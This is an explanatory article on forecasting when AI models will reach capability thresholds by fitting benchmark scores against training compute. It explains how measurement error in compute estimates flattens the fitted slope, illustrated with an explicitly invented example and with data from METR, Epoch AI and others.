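# Forecasting AI capability thresholds when both compute and benchmark scores are measured with error

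## What a threshold forecast needs and where its errors enter

A capability threshold is a stated level on a scale of AI ability, such as the level at which a system can finish a month-long software project unaided. A threshold forecast estimates when AI models will reach that level. One common approach starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Models with more training compute tend to score higher on tests of ability. A forecaster can therefore fit a line to the compute and scores of past models, extend it to the threshold, and estimate the compute required. The forecaster then projects when developers will train a model with that much compute.

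Both variables in the fit are estimates. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders reconstruct it from hardware, spending and other clues. Benchmark scores depend on which questions the test contains and how the evaluators run it. Errors in the scores mainly make the forecast less precise, but errors in the compute figures also change the slope of the fitted line, so it reaches a distant threshold in the wrong place.

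The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) divides quantitative AI forecasting into expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-centric models and extrapolation of measured trends. A fitted line of capability against compute draws on the last two. It rests on observable data, which the review counts as a strength of trend extrapolation, but the review also warns that extrapolation assumes continuity and that the link between benchmark scores and general ability is unclear.

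### The parts of a forecast

A threshold forecast needs a capability scale, an input, a fitted line, a threshold and a path of future compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) has all five. Its capability scale is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

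The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study by the evaluation organisation METR. METR assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes through 50%. The horizon was about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025).

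Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend against release date and found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days. This approach needs no compute figures, but it assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same pace. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen if compute growth slowed. They first checked whether the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, it did so over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families.

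Whitfill and colleagues divided OpenAI's past growth in time horizon by its past growth in research compute, then applied that ratio to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which show growth slowing from about 2028. The 50% time horizon then reaches one month in 2033. If compute instead keeps to its old trend, it does so in 2029. Both calculations use the same threshold and ratio, so the four-year difference comes entirely from the compute path. The result also depends on an assumption they call contestable, that compute and not research labour limits progress in algorithms. They also estimated the historical compute series by converting spending in dollars into FLOP, which took some guesswork about chips, prices and how fully OpenAI used its hardware.

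### Why compute goes on a log scale and scores on a logit scale

Sarma and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. On a linear axis, the newest few models would take up nearly the whole width and all the older ones would bunch up near zero. Forecasters therefore use the base-10 logarithm, which turns 10^25 FLOP into 25 and 10^26 FLOP into 26, so one unit is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. At these growth rates, compute climbs one unit in about 1.3 to 1.7 years, so an error of one unit in the compute requirement would shift the forecast date by about that much.

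The logarithm also suits the errors in compute estimates, because an estimate that may be off by a factor of three in either direction is off by up to 0.48 units on a base-10 log scale, whatever the model's size.

Capability appears to rise roughly linearly with log compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found this after using 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, without assuming anything about compute. In three families of Llama models, each with a fixed training recipe, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units of capability on average, around two thirds of the gap they estimate between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The increase ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 units across the families, so the evidence is stronger for a linear relation than for any particular slope.

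Benchmark scores need a different treatment because they stop at 0% and 100%. A straight line through percentages will sooner or later predict a score of 110%. Real scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid: they creep upwards while the test is far too hard, climb quickly through the middle, and flatten as the model runs out of questions to get right. Ho and colleagues write this as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

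where σ is the standard sigmoid, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. C is a latent capability, an unobserved ability that the scores are taken to reflect. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

The logit of a score p, written as a fraction, is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Applying it to the equation above gives α(C − D), which is linear in C. If C is also linear in log compute, then so is the logit of the score, and we can use ordinary line-fitting.

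A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Ten percentage points add 0.4 to the logit between 50% and 60%, but 2.5 between 89% and 99%, about six times as much. The logit scale also magnifies measurement errors near 100%. If evaluators record 99% for a model whose true score is 98%, the logit moves by 0.7, while the same one-point error at 50% moves it by 0.04. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit.

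The plain logit also assumes that the sigmoid runs from 0 to 1, which is often wrong. As Ho and colleagues note, random guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and faulty questions can hold even a perfect model below 100%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore fits curves whose floor and ceiling are free parameters. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which models pass rates against the logarithm of compute, also estimates the ceiling from the data. With a floor L and a ceiling A, the matching transformation is ln((p − L) / (A − p)). A score of 30% on a four-option test has a plain logit of −0.8, but setting the floor at 25% lowers the value to −2.6, because random guessing alone would earn most of that score.

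Time horizons have no upper limit and need no logit. Forecasters take their logarithm, as they do with compute.

### The model in four lines

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the compute a developer really used, and y the model's true capability on a suitable scale. No dataset contains either. A forecaster has w, the recorded compute (also as a logarithm), and v, the recorded score after any transformation. Four lines connect them:

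- True compute: x
- Recorded compute: w = x + u
- True capability: y = a + bx + q
- Recorded score: v = y + e

The numbers a and b are the intercept and slope of the true trend. Measurement error is the gap between a recorded value and the true value of the same quantity; u is this error in compute and e is this error in the score. The remaining term, q, is the real scatter, which statisticians call equation error. It consists of true differences in capability between models of equal compute, which would remain if every figure in the dataset were perfect. Kelly (2007), in *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data*, sets out the same structure for astronomical objects, which differ for physical reasons that the regression leaves out and which astronomers also measure imperfectly.

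AI models vary considerably in true capability, even when developers train them with the same amount of compute. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 publicly available models and attributed the variation between model families to how efficiently each family converts training compute into capability.

The terms q and e look identical on a chart, since each moves a point up or down. *Linear Regression for Astronomical Data with Measurement Errors and Intrinsic Scatter* advises against combining these two sources of scatter and treats them separately to avoid bias. One reason, according to Kelly, is that an analyst who ignores real scatter and weights each point only by its measurement precision lets a few precisely measured objects dominate the fit, although those objects may lie far from the trend. Another reason,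 specific to forecasting, is that the next model will truly sit above or below the line by its own q, so q affects whether that model crosses the threshold, whereas e affects only the score the evaluators record.

In the simplest form of the model, u, q and e average zero and are unrelated to x and to each other. The error u is then a classical error, meaning that the recorded value scatters around the true one. With a Berkson error, the true value scatters around the recorded one, as might happen if an analyst assigned the same typical compute figure to a whole group of models. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, a paper on radiation doses, explains that classical error flattens a fitted slope and Berkson error leaves it unbiased.

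AI data fit these assumptions poorly. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in time horizon are highly correlated between models, because a task suite that happens to be easy raises the estimate for all of them. Newer models also tend to be both larger and better trained, so q can rise with x. When it does, a line fitted to models from many years attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute.

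### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. They describe a whole population of models, so there is no sampling noise and any gap between a fitted line and the true line is bias. All the distributions are normal, and the errors are independent of one another and of true compute.

| Quantity | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|
| True log10 compute, x | mean 25, standard deviation 1 |
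| True capability, y | 140 + 10(x − 25) + q |
| Real scatter, q | standard deviation 3 points |
| Score error, e | standard deviation 2 points |
| Compute error, u | standard deviation 0.61 orders of magnitude |
| Capability threshold | 165 points |
| True crossing point | 10^27.5 FLOP |

Each order of magnitude of compute adds ten points. The threshold of 165 points is 25 points above the average model, so the trend needs 2.5 more orders of magnitude to reach it. The average model's compute is 10^25 FLOP, so the trend reaches the threshold at 10^27.5, or about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. With a compute error of 0.61 orders of magnitude, roughly two thirds of the recorded figures lie within a factor of four of the truth. The real scatter is equivalent to 0.3 orders of magnitude, so a model one standard deviation above the trend line performs like a model on the line with twice its compute, and would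 reach 165 points with about half the compute that the trend requires.

### Why error in compute flattens the line

In the invented example, some of the models with a recorded compute of 10^27 FLOP, two units above the mean, really used that much. Others used less but were overestimated, and a few used more but were underestimated. The overestimated models outnumber the underestimated ones because most models lie closer to 10^25 FLOP, which leaves more models below the group than above it. True compute in the group therefore averages only about 10^26.5 FLOP, and the average score is about 155, while the true line at 10^27 FLOP gives 160.

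The reverse happens at the low end. Models recorded at 10^23 FLOP actually average about 10^23.5, and they score about 125 where the true line gives 120. Because scores are too low for the recorded compute at the high end and too high at the low end, a line fitted to the recorded points is flatter than the true line. This flattening is called attenuation. For classical error, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability ratio λ, the share of the variance in recorded compute that comes from variance in true compute.

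*The Same Problem by Different Names* (Fontanari and Santos, 2026) shows that attenuation has the same mathematics as regression to the mean, which is familiar from medicine. Doctors who select patients with very high blood pressure on Monday will find lower readings on Tuesday without treating anyone, because the selection favoured patients whose readings were temporarily high.

Vertical errors, unlike errors in compute, don't bias the slope. Suppose the compute figures were exact. Among models at 10^27 FLOP, q and e would push scores up as often as down, and the average would stay at 160. The same would hold at every other level of compute, so the points would scatter more widely around the line without changing its slope. A forecaster with few models would be less certain of the slope, but could reduce that uncertainty by collecting more models.

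Adding more models does not correct for u. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that error in the input widens its recorded range, and that averaging over more points does not remove this extra width. In the invented example, the standard deviation of recorded compute is about 1.17 instead of 1, but the scores have no matching extra spread. *Measurement Error Models in Astronomy* (2011) adds that input error leads an ordinary fit to understate the uncertainty of its slope. The fitted line is therefore too flat and its error bar too short. For a threshold well above the average model's score, this line overestimates the compute needed and puts the crossing too late.

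### The order of work

The forecaster first chooses the threshold, the capability scale and the models to include, because the size of every error depends on those choices. The forecaster must then estimate the size of the errors before correcting for them. If the data are normally distributed, the recorded values alone are not enough to determine how much of the spread in compute is error. Fontanari and Santos point out that the standard correction for attenuation works only if the error variance is known or can be estimated independently.

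Once the forecaster knows the error sizes, they can correct the slope, and then must check whether a single line fits the whole period or the trend changed partway through. The forecaster converts the result to a date only after this check, because the conversion multiplies any error in the slope by the distance to the threshold and then adds the uncertainty of the compute path. Finally, the forecaster tests the method on models left out of the fit.

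## Choosing the threshold, the capability scale and the models to include

Forecasters can measure capability by the score on a single benchmark, by a time horizon, or by an index that combines many benchmarks. The choice of scale limits which thresholds they can forecast. It also limits which models they can include in the fit, because each model must have both a value on that scale and a compute figure.

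### Benchmark, time horizon or index

A single benchmark is the easiest scale to understand, because a model crosses a threshold of 80% by answering 80% of the questions correctly. But each benchmark can only be used to tell models apart within a narrow range of ability. Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other extreme, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

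Epoch AI, which publishes an index of AI capability, estimates that the expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of the index. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same rise takes about 35 points. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year on the original version of the scale, which converts to roughly 13 to 16 index points. At that pace, ARC-AGI would distinguish between frontier models for about a year, and WeirdML for two to three years. Longer forecasts need a scale that remains informative after models saturate any single test.

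Time horizons have units that people outside the field can interpret, since most have some idea of what a month of skilled work involves. However, the longest tasks in the suite limit how long a horizon can be measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, acknowledged that few were beyond the latest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

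Near that limit, the estimates depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons by less. A correction like this also makes the trend less steep, because it lowers recent horizons more than earlier ones.

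An index can keep measuring progress when individual tests saturate, because its maintainers can add harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, but its values mean little by themselves. According to the discussion around *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index is general but abstract, with no human baseline and no value that stands for human-level AI, while METR's horizon is concrete but covers a narrower set of tasks.

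### How overlapping benchmarks put models on one scale

The index uses the sigmoid equation from the previous section, written for each model m and each benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Each model has a single capability C_m on all benchmarks, and each benchmark has a single difficulty D_b and slope α_b for all models, so we can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

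Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model P takes only the older test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model Q takes both tests. It scores 88% on the older one, and the logit of 88% is about 2, so Q is about two units above P. It scores 12% on the newer one, and the logit of 12% is about −2, so the newer test's difficulty is about two units above Q. Model R takes only the newer test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. R is therefore about four units above P, although they have no test in common.

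In real data the slopes are unknown too, and one bridging model is not enough to estimate both the slope and the difficulty of a new test. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks and estimated all the parameters together. The scores still determine only relative positions, because the predictions stay the same if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretch the scale and shrink the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's error bar describes its position relative to them.

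The resulting scale agrees fairly well with time horizons. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of METR's horizon from the index with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median R² of 0.62 when they used each of the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. When Epoch AI launched its version of the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. A forecaster can therefore convert between index points and time horizons, at least over the range where both have data.

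However, a single score doesn't show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. The scale is also least reliable at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. A forecaster who sets the threshold at one of these difficulty estimates may therefore set it too high.

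### Which models belong in the fit

The slope of capability against compute depends on which models are included. The slope of 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute came from single Llama families. When Ho and colleagues pooled all models with compute estimates, the slope rose to 0.51, with a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.55. They regard the pooled figure as biased upwards for this purpose because it includes some of the gains from better algorithms.

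The further the threshold is above today's best model, the more the two slopes differ in the compute they imply. Suppose the threshold is 1.65 units above that model, which is three years of progress at the recent pace. Developers would then need 4.3 more orders of magnitude of compute under the within-family slope, or 3.3 under the pooled slope. The within-family slope is appropriate for forecasting what compute alone would achieve with today's methods. Forecasters who expect algorithms to keep improving alongside compute as they did before can use the pooled slope, but adding a separate term for algorithmic progress would count it twice, since the slope already includes it.

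Developers train distilled models on the outputs of a larger model, but a distilled model's compute figure leaves out the larger model's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the main analysis. Including them, which also brought in the Qwen 2.5 family, lowered the within-family slope only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37.

Some forecasters fit the trend only to models that set a record on release, because such models will probably cross the threshold first. This favours models that truly perform above the trend and models whose measured scores happen to be too high. The fitted line therefore describes record-holders rather than typical models.

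### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains?

A straight-line forecast assumes that each further order of magnitude of compute adds the same number of points, which is ten in the invented example. Suppose the data stop at 155 points and the scale compresses above that level, so that an order of magnitude adds only eight. The trend would then reach 165 points at about 10^27.75 FLOP instead of 10^27.5, and the change in slope could not be detected from the data because they stop where it begins.

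*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* raises the concern that a ten-point gain early on can represent a different amount of progress from a ten-point gain later, because benchmark designers may cluster their tasks around one level of difficulty. According to the post, this is less of a concern for natural units such as time horizons.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no available scale, including time horizons, has equal steps. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability in equal steps, that upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale the upgrade is a more plausible 1.3 doublings, but then the apparent size of the advance depends on the analyst's choice of scale.

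The size of a step on a capability index also depends on a modelling choice. Because the index uses the logistic curve, it treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. Lewis accepts that swapping one common curve for another would not change the broad picture. His larger objection is to the assumption that all benchmarks share a curve of the same shape, apart from shifts and stretches. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models, and any rescaling that preserves the order is equally valid. Designers also build new benchmarks to separate the current models, so the scale can change as new models appear.

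Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain on its index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about may not be linear in index points.

The best reply to Lewis is that a threshold forecast does not need a scale with equal steps of true capability. Rescaling the axis moves the threshold along with the models, so it does not change which models have crossed. The forecaster needs only a scale on which the relation with compute has been linear and will stay linear up to the threshold. One reader of Lewis's essay made a similar point from engineering, where people identify the outcome they need, find quantities they can measure, and keep testing whether those quantities predict the outcome. Lewis calls extrapolating a trend to a set threshold "fine in itself", but adds that the threshold alone must then connect the number to what people care about.

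This reply works for a threshold defined by something observable, such as finishing a specified kind of project, but it does not support a claim that AI will be "twice as capable" by some year. It also does not show that the line will stay straight. A forecaster can refit the index with differently shaped curves and see whether the crossing point moves. A large shift would be strong evidence against the forecast, but a small one would support it only weakly, because the scale could still bend above the range of the data.

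### How few models have both measurements

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones, but Costa found that the public data could not support the intended analysis. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems, using evidence up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. Costa chose systems that the analysis needed or that were important in their own right, so the counts describe this sample and not all frontier models.

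| Systems in Costa's audit | With a METR 50% horizon | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with a compute estimate | 7 | 1 |
| Closed, without a compute estimate | 19 | 0 |
| Open-weight, all with a compute estimate | 0 | 35 |

Only seven systems have both compute and benchmark measurements. Compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. With a capability index, open-weight models can enter the fit because they have scores on many ordinary benchmarks. But an index does not supply the missing compute for the newest closed models, which are often nearest the threshold.

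The scores also come from few sources. Costa counted 71 substantive quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, and 52 of them (73.2%) came from METR's time horizon programme. The share is high partly because Costa's audit was meant to relate compute to METR's horizons, but a flaw in METR's tasks could still affect all 52 results.

Many standard methods for incomplete data assume that values are missing at random, meaning that the chance a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, given the data the analyst has recorded. Costa considers this unlikely for compute, because disclosure varies with the developer, the date and whether the model is open. A developer might withhold a figure because it is unusually large, or because rivals could infer from it how efficient its methods are.

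These two motives affect the fit differently. If developers hid only their largest training runs, the remaining models would still scatter evenly around the true line, but they would cover a narrower range of compute. The slope would be less certain, and attenuation would be worse because the compute errors would be larger relative to the remaining spread. If developers with better methods are also more secretive, a line fitted to the disclosed models will be too low for theirs. In the invented example, suppose that models with undisclosed compute lie three points above the line through the others. They would reach 165 points at 10^27.2 FLOP, half the compute that the line implies, so a forecaster who used only disclosed models would predict too late a date for their crossing.

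Analysts can give each missing compute figure a plausible range, refit the line at both ends of the ranges, and report how far the crossing point moves. This is better than filling each gap with the average of the disclosed models, which would build the same mistake into the data. Costa accepts that a trend fitted against release date, like that of Kwa and colleagues, may still be useful when compute is missing.

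### Joining two versions of a test

A long series of scores usually spans more than one version of a test. To join the versions, an analyst needs models with results on both, and can then fit a linking equation. For time horizons this is

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon).

If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and a constant correction is enough. If β is above 1, the new version widens the ratios between models' horizons. Costa used seven systems to link METR's suite 1.0 to suite 1.1 and estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, an eightfold difference between two models on the old suite would become roughly a twelvefold difference on the new one. An analyst who charted early models on the old suite and later models on the new one would see progress speed up even if the true pace had stayed the same.

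METR's own figures are consistent with some stretching among recent models. The doubling time for models from 2023 onwards fell from about 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one, while the doubling time for the whole series hardly changed. Costa also used METR's measurements, so this is not independent confirmation.

The estimate of 1.206 is rough, since leaving out one system at a time gives values from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa also treated the old horizons as exact. Random error in them would flatten the slope, just as compute error flattens a capability trend, so the true stretch may be larger. The slope can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on a logit scale, which suggests a simple shift in difficulty, but 1.31 on raw percentages.

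With so few systems, each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 31 shared systems for the METR suites and 23 for the MMLU pair, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing systems from across the range of old scores could reduce those numbers.

In the invented example, suppose a revised test moves every score 10% further from the average, but the forecaster leaves the threshold at 165. The fitted slope becomes 11 points per order of magnitude of compute, and the trend appears to cross the threshold at 10^27.3 FLOP instead of 10^27.5. At recent rates of compute growth, the forecast is about four months too early.

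### Rules for writing down a threshold

A good threshold lets people who disagree about AI look at the same published results and agree on whether a model has crossed it. Costa recommends that forecasters report the target, the benchmark version, and the exact system with its tools and computing budget. Those recommendations and the problems above lead to the following rules:

- Name the test, its version and the organisation whose results count. State in advance how to link a new version, how many shared models the link requires, and when the question becomes void.
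- For an index, name the edition, because Epoch AI warns that adding new data can shift the values of old models. Give the threshold in ordinary scores as well. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark.
- Choose a threshold that the test can measure. A suite whose longest task takes a day cannot confirm a one-month horizon.
- For a time horizon, state the success rate and the group of people whose working time defines it. Lewis points out that timing a more or less able group would multiply all the durations by a roughly constant factor. If the group took twice as long, models would reach "one month" one doubling time sooner.
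- Specify the model, its tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computation it may use while answering. A larger allowance can raise the score of an unchanged model.
- Say which date counts, and what happens if nobody tests a model that has probably crossed. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models well after their release and skip others entirely.
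- Say whether the fitted trend must reach the threshold or whether one model's recorded score is enough.

The last rule matters a lot in the invented example. The trend reaches 165 points at 10^27.5 FLOP, but recorded scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, from real scatter and score error combined. If developers train ten models with the same compute, the highest recorded score will on average be about 5.5 points above the trend. Ten models trained with about 10^26.9 FLOP each would therefore typically include one with a recorded score of 165. If the threshold is "the first publicly released model with a recorded score of at least 165 on edition 1 of the index, dated by its release", the forecaster should expect a crossing at roughly a quarter of the compute at which the trend reaches 165.

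## Error in the compute figures and what it does to the slope

Epoch AI maintains a large database of training compute estimates. Its documentation page *Estimation* explains how Epoch calculates each figure and how wrong the figure might be. A forecaster can use this to estimate the size of the compute error, and from that how much the error flattens the fitted line.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

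If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count the arithmetic operations, which requires a description of the model's architecture and training data. Running one token (a word or part of a word) forwards through a standard network takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. For a language model of the usual transformer design, this gives

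compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data.

Even for a well-documented model, two reasonable counts can differ. Epoch AI counted layer by layer for the original 2017 transformer and got about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula gives 9.6 × 10^18, mainly because it includes the embedding tables' parameters, which the computer looks up without doing arithmetic. The gap is only 0.14 orders of magnitude.

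The other main method starts from the hardware. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the training run achieves. Utilisation in large training runs is usually 30% to 50%. For iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT, the developer reported about 2,500 days of training time on V100 chips. Epoch AI's calculation is

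2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch AI had to assume the utilisation of 0.3. A value of 0.5 would raise the estimate by 0.22 orders of magnitude. It also had to assume that the developer used 16-bit numbers, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. This kind of assumption can matter more. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI says that not knowing the number format and chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude.

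If information about both a model's architecture and its hardware is scarce, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores. Using models with known compute, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores.

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* bases its compute estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra on both benchmark imputation and hardware details. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI used its own estimate for Claude Sonnet 3.5, an earlier and smaller model, and the likely scale of competitors' models. If the Sonnet estimate is too high, the Opus estimate probably is too, so the errors in these figures are not independent.

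### From confidence classes to standard deviations

Epoch AI gives each entry in the database a confidence class, which it defines as a 90% confidence interval. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so dividing the half-width of the interval by 1.645 gives the standard deviation of the error in log10 compute.

| Confidence class | 90% interval | Half-width in orders of magnitude | Standard deviation |
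|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | about 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | about 1.5 | 0.91 |

The compute error in the invented example is 0.61, as if every model were in the Likely class.

These values are only a starting point. The class reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a model with well-known compute can be Speculative because its dataset size is unknown. In that case, the class overstates the compute error. The class is also much coarser than the reasoning behind some estimates. Epoch AI records 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 and calls it Speculative, which implies an interval from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27. But Epoch AI writes in its notes that the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. If that narrower range were a 90% interval,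 the standard deviation would be 0.18, a fifth of the value for the class. The narrower range may be overconfident, but a forecaster should at least read the notes for the few models that most affect the fit.

The conversion also requires a recent copy of the data, because Epoch AI adopted the 90% definition only in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*.

### How much the slope flattens

Ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, estimates the slope as the covariance of the input and the outcome divided by the variance of the input. The recorded input is w = x + u and the recorded score is v = a + bx + q + e. If u, q and e are unrelated to x and to one another, the only variation that w and v share comes from x, so

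cov(w, v) = b · var(x).

The variance of w includes the error as well:

var(w) = var(x) + var(u).

Dividing one by the other gives

fitted slope = λb, where λ = var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)).

The reliability ratio λ therefore depends on how large the errors are compared with the true spread of compute. In the table below, every model in the sample belongs to the same confidence class.

| Confidence class | λ when true compute has standard deviation 1 | λ when true compute has standard deviation 0.5 |
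|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Likely | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Speculative | 0.55 | 0.23 |

In the invented example, λ is 0.73 and the slope falls from 10 points per order of magnitude to 7.3. The fitted line still passes through the average model, at 10^25 FLOP and 140 points, but gaining the remaining 25 points requires 3.4 more orders of magnitude of compute. The line therefore reaches the threshold at 10^28.4 FLOP instead of 10^27.5, an estimate about 8 times too high.

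The overshoot, in orders of magnitude, equals var(u)/var(x) times the true distance from the average model to the threshold, so a threshold twice as far away would double the overshoot. The fitted line would overestimate the required compute by a factor of 1.7 if all the compute figures were Confident, and by a factor of about 120 if they were all Speculative.

Real datasets mix the classes. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, show that the flattening then depends on the average error variance. Suppose half the models in the invented example were Confident and half Speculative. Their average error variance would be 0.46, which gives a λ of 0.68. This mix flattens the slope more than if every model were Likely, because variance squares the errors and the Speculative half therefore contributes most of the average.

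#### Why frontier-only samples suffer most

Forecasters often prefer to fit only frontier models, which seem most relevant to the next threshold. But frontier models of the same period have similar amounts of compute, so the true spread is small, while the errors are at least as large as before. Suppose a forecaster in the invented example uses only models from leading developers, whose true compute averages 10^26 FLOP with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. With Likely figures, the fitted slope is 4.0. Although the average model is now closer to the threshold, the line reaches 165 points only at 10^29.7 FLOP, more than 150 times the compute actually needed. Fitting only the short period since a change in trend causes the same problem.

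How the forecaster selects the models also matters. If the forecaster keeps only the models in the original invented population with recorded compute above 10^26 FLOP, the expected slope stays at 7.3, because the cut does not change the average score at any recorded level that remains. But the formula for λ no longer works, because the cut favours models with overestimated compute and the errors no longer average zero. The variance of recorded compute in this group is about 0.30, which is less than the error variance of 0.37. A forecaster who subtracted the error variance from the recorded variance to find the true variance would get a negative number.

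Adding release date to the regression can have much the same effect as narrowing the sample. Forecasters add it to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Kelly warns, however, that measurement error can have stronger and less predictable effects when a regression has several inputs. Because compute rises with date, the regression estimates the effect of compute only from the differences in compute that date does not explain. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the invented example, λ falls from 0.73 to 0.40. The date term then absorbs part of the lost effect, and the forecaster credits algorithms with gains that came from compute.

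Compute error also makes models with equal compute look more different than they are. *Measurement Error Models in Astronomy* shows that error in the input inflates the estimate of real scatter. In the invented example, the recorded scores vary around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. A forecaster who correctly allowed for the 2-point score error but ignored the compute error would put the real scatter at 6 points, twice its true value. Since exceptional models are often the first to cross a threshold, this forecaster would overestimate the scores that matter most for the forecast.

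Dividing the fitted slope by λ would undo the flattening if λ were known exactly. But when λ is 0.23, the division more than quadruples both the slope and its sampling error. *Measured or Real* (2026), which covers noise in measurements computed from trained models, advises correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by their upper confidence bounds. Using the upper bounds makes the correction smaller and lowers the risk of overcorrecting.

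### Is a published best guess classical or Berkson?

The derivation of λ assumed classical error. With Berkson error, the true value scatters around the recorded one, so we can write x = w + r, where r is unrelated to w, and substitute this into the equation for the score:

v = a + bw + (br + q + e).

The compute error is now in the brackets with the other vertical errors. It widens the scatter around the line but leaves the slope at b.

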